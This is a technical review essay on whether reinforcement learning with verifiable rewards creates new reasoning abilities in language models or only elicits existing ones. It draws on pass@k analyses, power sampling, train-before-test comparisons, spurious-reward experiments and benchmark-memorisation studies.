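C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one correct answer. If 2 of 256 answers are correct and k is 128, the estimate is 75%. Putting the observed rate of 2/256 into the first formula gives 63%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The standard estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. It is still noisy when k is close to n, and at k = n it is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

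### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of ten test problems 2% of the time. A tuned model solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three.

| Samples per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 16 | 28% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The tuned model is far ahead on a single attempt, but the base model catches up at about 60 attempts and has solved nearly every problem by 256. With that many attempts, and some way to recognise a right answer, the base model can solve three problems that the tuned model can't.

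The curves can cross even when the tuned model has learned something new. Suppose the base model never solves one of the seven problems that the tuned model usually gets right. At 256 samples the base model now scores 89% and the tuned model still scores 70%, so the curves still cross, even though training has added a solution the base model lacked. An average over problems hides this, so researchers also need to compare the models problem by problem.

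Reinforcement learning can cause a crossing because it reinforces only the answers it samples. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, considers a problem with two kinds of correct solution, one that the model already finds and another that has a tiny probability ε. The chance that a batch of k samples includes the second kind is at most about kε. With eight samples and an ε of 0.1%, that chance is less than 1%, so training mostly makes the first kind more common. The model's answers become more alike, so each extra sample adds less.

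In Yu's proof, this doesn't lower accuracy on the problem itself, because both kinds of solution are correct. It does lower accuracy on other problems if the approach that training favoured fails there and the neglected one would have worked.

### Yue and colleagues' experiments

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in many pairs of models. They concluded that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce but doesn't give them new ways of reasoning.

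| Task | Models before RLVR | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Base versions of Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct; a 14B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the first row compares base models with trained ones, because the other starting models had already been through some post-training.

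The team sampled 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the small AIME and AMC sets. Each base model and its trained version received the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models were ahead with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 samples. Oat-Zero 7B and DAPO 32B, two models known for strong AIME scores, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 problems but eventually lost the lead.

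The problem-by-problem comparison supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5 7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about fifty LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

In a further experiment, Qwen2.5 7B was trained with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level mathematics benchmark. The table shows some of the results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. GRPO is a widely used RLVR algorithm, and the other algorithms listed are alternatives.

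| Training | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |

These figures don't fit the paper's claim that base models consistently win on every benchmark as k grows. On MATH-500 at 256 samples, all six algorithms scored slightly above the base model, and on Omni-MATH three of the six matched or slightly beat it. These differences come from a handful of problems, so they are best treated as ties. The two GRPO rows are stronger evidence of narrowing, because 300 more training steps raised the single-attempt score on Omni-MATH by about 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

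The base model's 34.5% on a single attempt at MATH-500 also looks low, since Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.6%. Yue and colleagues report that base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical replies to the shared prompt, so part of the single-attempt gain probably comes from better formatting. Repeated sampling partly compensates for this problem, because a few of the many replies are in the right format.

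### Would the base model have written the trained model's solutions?

Yue and colleagues also asked how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. They measured *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(token t | earlier text) )

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and a low perplexity means that the text is predictable to the model. Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of two AIME problems from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers, so they consider the trained model's answers very likely outputs of the base model.

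Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a necessary step that the base model is unlikely to take. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%, yet the base model would take that step only once in 10,000 attempts. Low perplexity shows that the trained model's answers consist mostly of tokens that are likely under the base model, but not that the base model would reach the same solution within a realistic number of samples.

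For contrast, the team tested a model made by training Qwen2.5-Math 7B on DeepSeek R1's solutions. Its pass@k curve stayed clearly above the base model's throughout. So taking more samples doesn't let a base model catch up with every kind of post-trained model.

### How much of a high pass@k is luck?

A model with any chance of producing the right answer will eventually do so if sampled enough times, and on some tests guessing is enough. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on generated probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. The starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, solved every problem within 8,192 samples. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random would solve about 97% of the problems within 100 tries.

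AIME answers are harder to guess, because they can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would still solve about 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each, which is close to the 77% that the base model in Yue and colleagues' study solved. The score alone can't rule out luck, although the model's successes needn't be luck, because a language model doesn't guess evenly and may repeat the same wrong answer hundreds of times.

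Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the invented example, the base model covers all ten problems at τ = 2% and none at τ = 20%, while the tuned model covers seven at both. The two measures are related by

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 256, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 2%. A large-k score is almost entirely about whether a model succeeds very occasionally.

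GRPO training made the model much more reliable, even on five kinds of problem that differed from the training problems. The share of these problems it solved in at least a fifth of attempts rose from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share it solved in at least four fifths of attempts rose from 1.1% to 12.0%.

Cover@τ measures reliability well, but it doesn't identify guessing. A high threshold excludes hard problems that a model solves by sound reasoning once in a hundred attempts, as well as those it solves by lucky guesses. Whether a rare success reflects ability depends on how the model reached the answer.

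Yue and colleagues checked this by hand. On GSM8K, they read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

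The judgement isn't always easy. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct is for a problem that asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two attempts that end in contradictions, the model returns to the right equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The method is right, but the model reaches the correct answer of 73 only because the two errors cancel.

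Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a metric of their own, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the written reasoning is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5 32B with DAPO 32B on five mathematics tests, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each solution several times. They also read many cases themselves and found that the base model frequently reached right answers through flawed reasoning. They argue that trained models seem to lose their lead over the base model at large k because pass@k counts such answers as correct.

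This needn't contradict the hand checks. Most of a base model's correct answers to hard problems could rest on bad reasoning while at least one is sound, and Yue and colleagues required only one. Repeated sampling also magnifies the automatic judge's errors. If the judge wrongly approved 2% of flawed solutions, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 100 flawed solutions passed. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues also report results that count a solution only if every judgement of it is favourable.

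### Larger models, other settings and a test from 2026

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with GURU, a training set of 92,000 problems in six areas, including mathematics, programming and logic. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On AIME, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter model and its base crossed at k = 64, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the curves for the larger pair did not cross in the range tested. Both trained models stayed ahead of their base models on Zebra Puzzles, logic puzzles in which the solver matches people to houses and the like. The training set included such puzzles. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning adds less in mathematics because mathematics is so common in pre-training. They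 also cite a study in which much longer training produced strategies that did not appear in extensive sampling from the base model.

DAPO 32B did lose its lead on AIME in the earlier study, so model size alone doesn't determine whether a trained model stays ahead. The two studies also sampled differently. Yue and colleagues used a top-p of 0.95, while Cheng and colleagues' standard setting was 0.7, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens making up 70% of the probability. The lower setting may remove some of the unusual continuations that a base model needs to succeed after many samples. Cheng and colleagues found that raising the temperature or top-p improved pass@k at large k, and they advise caution in treating pass@k as the limit of a model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues had also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's,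 but it still fell short of the base model.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO and drew 512 answers per problem from both the base model and the trained model. This is twice the largest k they report, which makes the results at the largest k steadier. They also built a hybrid that samples each token from the base model unless the two models' top choices differ, in which case it uses the trained model's top choice. About 4% of the hybrid's tokens come from the trained model.

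| Samples per problem | Base | Trained | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead lasts past 128 samples but is gone by 256. By then the base model had solved 61.6% of the problems, far more than the roughly 23% expected from uniform random guessing. The base model missed 69% of the problems in 16 attempts, but it solved well over a third of those within 256.

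The hybrid nearly matches the trained model on one attempt and beats it by 6.1 points at 256, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model is about as large, but the interval for that lead just includes zero. The trained model's low score at large k therefore doesn't mean that its individual choices are bad, since the same choices solve more problems when added to the base model's more varied text. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove training created new solutions, because the hybrid needs both models at every step and no finite number of samples reveals everything a model could write.

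Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, alone recovered 35% of the single-attempt gain. The trained model's later choices added more than that. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" made the base model much worse.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good solutions more frequent, a better sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing whole answers x from a base model with probability proportional to

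p(x)^α, with α = 4

where p(x) is the probability the base model gives to the complete answer. Raising it to a power makes likely answers even more likely relative to the rest. They call this the power distribution.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it works one token at a time. For example, a model might have two possible openings, the first leading to one answer with a probability of 40% and the second to two answers with 30% each. The second opening is more likely overall, so sampling at a temperature of 1/4 picks it about five times in six. The power distribution compares complete answers, so it favours an opening that leads to one likely answer over one that leads to several less likely ones. Here, 0.4⁴ is larger than 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so sampling from the power distribution picks the first opening about three times in five.

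Computing these probabilities exactly is infeasible because it would require summing over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them with the standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version depending mainly on how its p(x)^α compares with the old one's. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. On MATH-500, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it doesn't use an answer key.

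| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

Power sampling came within four points of the GRPO models on MATH-500, and those models had trained on similar problems. On HumanEval, a programming test outside that training, it outperformed them. This is stronger evidence of usable ability than a high pass@k, because power sampling returns one answer and nobody has to pick the correct one from many samples. But for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, lowering the temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, so ordinary sampling was a weak baseline.

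Power sampling helped much less in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On MATH-500 it improved three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, or 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME it didn't consistently help. Qwen3 4B scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems with power sampling and 10.0% without it, while the trained model scored 23.1%. Long answers seem to be part of the difficulty, since power sampling roughly doubled the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition.

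Zhang and colleagues allowed longer answers than Karan and Du had but kept the same number of blocks and rewrites, so each block was more than twice as long. Karan and Du had warned that longer blocks need more rewrites. A better-tuned version might score higher on AIME. So far, the evidence that sharpening can substitute for reinforcement learning is limited to easier problems.

### Someone has to pick the right answer

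In the invented example, the base model writes 256 answers to each problem and about five of them are correct. Someone with an answer key can find those five, but a user without one who picks an answer at random will be right 2% of the time, as before. Yue and colleagues accept this and say they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical usefulness.

Taking the most common answer is one way to choose without a key. Zhang and colleagues' results for 16 samples show how far that gets on AIME:

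| Model | One attempt | Most common of 16 answers | Any of 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| Trained | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

Voting recovers only a third of the difference between the base model's single-attempt score and its pass@16. Even with 16 attempts and a vote, the base model does worse than the trained model with one attempt.

Some tasks have answers that can be checked automatically, such as programs that can be run against tests or formal proofs that software can verify. For these tasks, a base model with a high pass@k is useful to anyone who can generate enough samples. Other methods use a separate model to score the answers, but this limits them to tasks with a reliable verifier, as *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) points out about one extension of power sampling. Evaluators who allow many samples therefore also have to state how the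 final answer is chosen. With 256 samples and an answer key, Qwen3 4B could already solve as many AIME problems as its trained version, but with one sample and no key it could solve about half as many.

The number of samples needed also grows quickly with the length of a task. Suppose a task has 30 steps that must all be right, and a base model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 98%, the model completes the task more than half the time. The base model could already do every step, but no realistic number of samples would have produced a completed task.

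## What changes when both models are trained on the task before they are compared?

Sampling a base model hundreds of times gives it more chances to answer correctly, but it may still have rarely seen the question format. Researchers can address this by fine-tuning both the base model and the tuned model on the same practice questions, then testing them again. If the tuned model led only because it had already seen thousands of multiple-choice questions and the base model only a few, its lead should shrink.

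Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed training both models on the task before comparing them. They draw an analogy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the thin air. Afterwards, the organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

*Training on the test task* means using knowledge of a test's form when training a model, without necessarily using its questions. This can happen before post-training. Qwen's pre-training included instruction data, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pre-training text to look more like question answering. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which a classifier scores documents by how closely they resemble benchmark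 examples and the developers keep the top 10% of the text.

### Older and newer base models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. Newer models often use more computation, so the team separated the two effects with the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

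A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pre-training, c is the point where models begin to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, this data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples.

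| Comparison | Test | Gap before shared practice, points | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without extra practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without extra practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The last two rows report a check of the method. The team gave copies of the older models some practice, which produced a lead much like that of the newer models. They then removed the lead by training both groups. None of the remaining gaps is statistically significant.

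A further check, the "cloze" test, needed no training. The model is not shown a lettered list of options, and its answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. Switching MMLU to this format cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. On ARC-Challenge, the lead was 12.0 points with lettered options and 0.1 in cloze format. So the newer models had about the same knowledge as the older ones but were better at picking a letter.

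This is the paper's best evidence that familiarity explains the lead on MMLU, because the older models had no chance to learn any facts. The paper has no equivalent check for GSM8K, where the lead was larger and the 600,000 mathematics examples could have taught mathematics as well as layout.

### Base and tuned models after the same practice

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the idea to 61 base and instruction-tuned models on 24 tests. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each test, using up to 50,000 examples from that test's training set.

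Kendall's τ measures how well two tests agree on the ranking of the models. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ across pairs of tests rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the models were trained on the tasks, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs.

On Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, training on the task nearly closed the gap in rank between the base and tuned versions of two models. Before training, the base version of Gemma 2 9B ranked first and its tuned version 17th, while the base version of Qwen2.5 14B ranked second and its tuned version 24th. After training, the Gemma versions ranked first and second and the Qwen versions third and fourth. The tuned models had evidently not lost the knowledge. They had been at a disadvantage on this test, perhaps because chat-style replies didn't suit it.

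Zhang and colleagues call what they measure "model potential", and they still recommend direct testing to find out how a model performs as released. They also found that a base model's perplexity before fine-tuning predicted its test scores afterwards, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply erase differences from pre-training.

### Practising on the test questions without the answers

Many tests have no training set, and the choice of substitute can change the result. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on 1,000 examples, its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four sources the examples came from (*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, 2026).

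They therefore used reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model repeatedly attempts a single problem and earns a reward for the correct answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, which uses no answer key, the model writes 32 answers to each test question, and a program rewards those that match the most common one.

In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B led their base model by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel put every model through both stages, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the tuned ones. A Llama 3.2 3B model and its RL-trained version showed a similar pattern:

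| Test | Base, published | Trained, published | Base, after practice | Trained, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.6% | 50.0% | 40.5% | 46.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1% | 14.7% | 9.6% | 12.5% |

The published gaps were probably too large to begin with. The base score for Qwen2.5-Math 7B came from Liu and colleagues, whose results for that model depended heavily on the prompt.

The practice is also itself reinforcement learning, so the "base" model being compared has been through a form of post-training. The experiment shows that the earlier training, much of it with answer keys, gave these models little that a short run with one labelled example could not, but it doesn't show that the base model could have done as well before that run, for instance with a good prompt.

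Still, the second stage brings in no outside information about which answers are right. If the model's most common answer is wrong, the training reinforces it. The improvement has to come from answers the model already favoured, or from habits it picked up while reinforcing them. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had learned something that carried over to new questions.

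One kind of tuned model, the version trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions, stayed ahead after both models were trained on the task. A similar model had also stayed ahead when Yue and colleagues used repeated sampling.

Scores also rose sharply on a medical test that asks for a diagnosis from a patient's history, examination and test results. Gemma 3 1B went from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. Without the labelled example, Qwen2.5 1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority. The method also doesn't suit programming, where two correct programs may look quite different.

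### Rewards that have little to do with the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* gives these gains on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain, points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
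| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Rewarding format alone produced 47% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. A random reward can't teach mathematics, so this model must already have been capable of most of what it gained.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% either way and a token has a probability of 90%. The lower limit is then 72%, which stops some of the downward pushes. The upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so it stops nothing. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down, so blocking only downward pushes makes it drift slowly upwards. A token at 2% has limits of 1.6% and 2.4%, both of which can take effect, so it does not get this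 upward drift. Training with random rewards therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

Qwen2.5-Math often writes out its reasoning as computer code, without running the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which may have no equally useful habit to strengthen.

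The starting score must also be measured carefully. Chandak and colleagues listed this paper first among those with weak baselines, and several later results support them. A follow-up to this paper by the same team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a "spurious prompt" that improves the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, again with gains for Qwen and none for Llama, and found that much of the gain only brought Qwen up to its score without a chat template. Changing the prompt could therefore have produced a large part of the gain from these rewards.

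### Did training bring out reasoning or remembered answers?

MATH-500 is a public test, and Qwen's models may have been pre-trained on its questions. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that spurious rewards raised the score by making the model recall answers it had memorised.

The researchers gave models only the beginning of a question and checked whether they could complete it and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Qwen3 8B showed signs of having memorised questions, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B did not. The researchers also tracked perplexity during training with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math kept getting better at predicting the answers even as it got worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo got worse at both.

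The team then copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and traced the recall to layers 18 to 20. Adjusting certain neurons in those layers could strengthen or weaken the effect.

This is good evidence that recall plays a part. It doesn't show how much of the gain is recall, because for the internal tests Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked. The model may have got some of those questions right because of a better layout or more reasoning in code. It also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which they consider free of leaks, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that this smaller gain came from format and abilities the model already had.

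Others doubt that leaked answers are the main cause. Chen et al. (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that spurious rewards can help outside contaminated settings, and they use training data that does not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This only partly answers the worry, because the test questions could still have leaked. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also work for Llama on some tasks, and attributes their success to how well the model already handles a task.

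On either account, training brought out something that was already in the model. The difference still matters for comparisons, because a mathematics test isn't meant to measure how well a model remembers answers. Wang and Heckel's main result uses the same Qwen2.5-Math models, partly on MATH-500, so some of the base model's recovery there could be recall. Testing on the other half of MATH-500 wouldn't reveal this if the model had memorised both halves.

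### Training on one example

If training mainly brings out existing abilities, it shouldn't need much data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained models on a single mathematics problem. Much of the improvement, but not all, came from correcting the format of answers. Putting the same example in the prompt, without training, raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%. This gain of 24.4 points is close to the 26.0 that Shao and colleagues report for training on one problem.

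*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology. The training could have taught the model a general habit, such as working in steps, that helped it use chemistry it had already learned, since a mathematics problem can't teach it new chemistry.

Training on one example can still involve a lot of training. In Wang and Heckel's reasoning experiments, the first stage ran for 100 rounds with 32 attempts in each, so the model made 3,200 attempts at the same problem. The example adds little outside information, but the repeated training has plenty of opportunity to change the model's default behavior.

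### When practice teaches

The main objection to training models before testing them is that training can create the ability it was supposed to reveal. Suppose one model can do long division and another can't, but they score the same after both train on 100,000 worked divisions. The equal scores would be poor evidence that the second model could divide before training.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that the benefit of training on the task levels off, so that enough of it leaves every model equally prepared. They take the fact that older models caught up as some evidence for this. But the older models would also have caught up if they had learned from that training what the newer ones learned in pre-training. This possibility matters little for comparing models that people will adapt anyway, which is the purpose of their work, but it matters a great deal for deciding what a base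 model could do before it was trained on the task.

In their results, smaller models without practice began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pre-training. After 64,000 practice examples, the threshold was 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times lower. The scores alone don't show whether the small models already had the knowledge and needed time to learn the format, or whether they learned some of what the test asks for from the practice examples.

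A small-scale study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), suggests that fine-tuning sometimes elicits an ability the model already has. It used artificial tasks, such as counting a symbol, so the researchers knew what the models had learned before fine-tuning. When a model already had a relevant ability, fine-tuning tended to put a thin "wrapper" around it. Elicitation is therefore a plausible mechanism, but it is seldom clear which abilities large models start with, because nobody has fully catalogued the text they learn from.

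There are three guards against mistaking teaching for elicitation, and each leaves a gap.

Both models should be trained on only a few examples, because a handful can show a format but can't cover much of a subject. LIMA's use of a thousand examples relies on the same reasoning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that more fine-tuning data let weaker models beat guessing. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the full dataset let every model checkpoint in the study do so. With that much data, the test no longer separates models that already had the ability from models that acquired it during fine-tuning. With few examples, though, a model may fail only because it needed more practice with the format.

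One safeguard is to leave the knowledge being tested out of the training. The practice questions for MMLU came from other tests, and training on them also removed most of the newer models' lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Rewarding only format is stricter, because the rewards give no information about which answers are correct. This safeguard works well for facts but is harder to apply to mathematics, where almost any worked problem also demonstrates a method.

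Researchers can train a control model that lacks the ability. If the control improves as much as the model under study, the training is probably teaching the ability. *Mirage or Method?* has a result of roughly this kind. Reinforcement learning with majority votes brought little or no improvement on tasks the models had no initial grasp of, so this sort of training doesn't seem to create ability from nothing, at least within the study's 30 training steps. It is hard to know that the control lacks the ability, because its failures are open to the same doubts as the base model's. Researchers can get around this by using invented facts or artificial tasks that the control can't have seen. The control should also be about as large as the model under study, since a much smaller one might fail only because it learns more slowly.

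The last safeguard is the most informative because it tests the practice itself. It works best when every model also gets the same small training budget.

### When practice fails to bring out the ability

However, fine-tuning doesn't always bring out everything a model can do, as chess experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed in 2024. The model received the moves so far either as one block of standard notation or as a conversation, with the two players' moves in alternating messages. A chess player would hardly notice the difference.

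Before fine-tuning, some prompts led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and others more than 25%. Fine-tuning on good moves removed most of the difference among prompts that used the single block. Models fine-tuned on the same chess data in alternating messages still made more illegal moves. None of the fine-tuned chat models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues text. When given a tournament-style record, it made illegal moves in at most about 0.25% of cases.

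Someone who had fine-tuned only on the conversational format would have underestimated the model's chess ability. More data or a heavier form of fine-tuning might have closed the gap. GPT-3.5 had also probably seen an unusual amount of chess in standard notation, so the size of the effect may be different for other tasks. But the experiments show that a model's score after fine-tuning in one format is not an upper bound on what it can do in another.

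Whether a model can produce a fact also depends on the question format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model could produce the same facts in different formats during pre-training. The model could complete sentences with them from about 70,000 training steps and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions from 99,000, but it couldn't answer negated multiple-choice questions until 868,000. For most of that training, a tester who used only the negated questions would have concluded that the model didn't know facts it could already state. An evaluator who fine-tunes a base model therefore still has to try different formats.

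## When has post-training added a capability?

Post-training, like practice on a task, may teach a model a skill or reveal one it already has. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to separate the two. They define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can in practice produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes a behaviour in that set more frequent, and creates a capability if it adds a behaviour from outside the set.

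We need the words "in practice" because softmax gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. A base model could in principle write a correct proof of any provable theorem by luck. If we counted everything a model could possibly write as a capability, post-training could never add one.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

| Situation | How the base model does | What post-training has to do |
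|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already behaves this way in ordinary sampling | Make the behaviour steady |
| Tail reweighting | Succeeds rarely, but often enough to show up in many samples | Find the successes and reinforce them |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Fails because success needs a chain of unlikely steps | Change how the model makes its attempts, for example with search, tools or rewards for single steps |
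| Unsupported | Never comes near success | Supply new information, or start from a better model |

Much of instruction following and formatting belongs in the first row. Li and Liu consider tail reweighting the easiest to mistake for the creation of a new capability, because scores can jump when a rare success becomes common.

A base model that gets each step of a 30-step task right 60% of the time completes the whole task about once in 4.5 million attempts. This is a barrier to training with a reward for finished tasks, because the reward would almost never arrive. But if a program checks every step and lets the model retry only the step that failed, the same model needs about 50 single-step attempts on average to finish the task.

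### Why training near the base model reweights it

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then looks for the distribution q that maximises

average reward − β · D_KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the base model's distribution over answers to one question, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

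To find the best q, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. If the move increased the total, q wasn't the best distribution. At the best q, therefore, adding probability must be worth the same for every answer. Apart from a constant, that worth is R(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)), where R(y) is the reward for answer y. Setting it to the same number for all answers and solving for q gives

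q(y) = p(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

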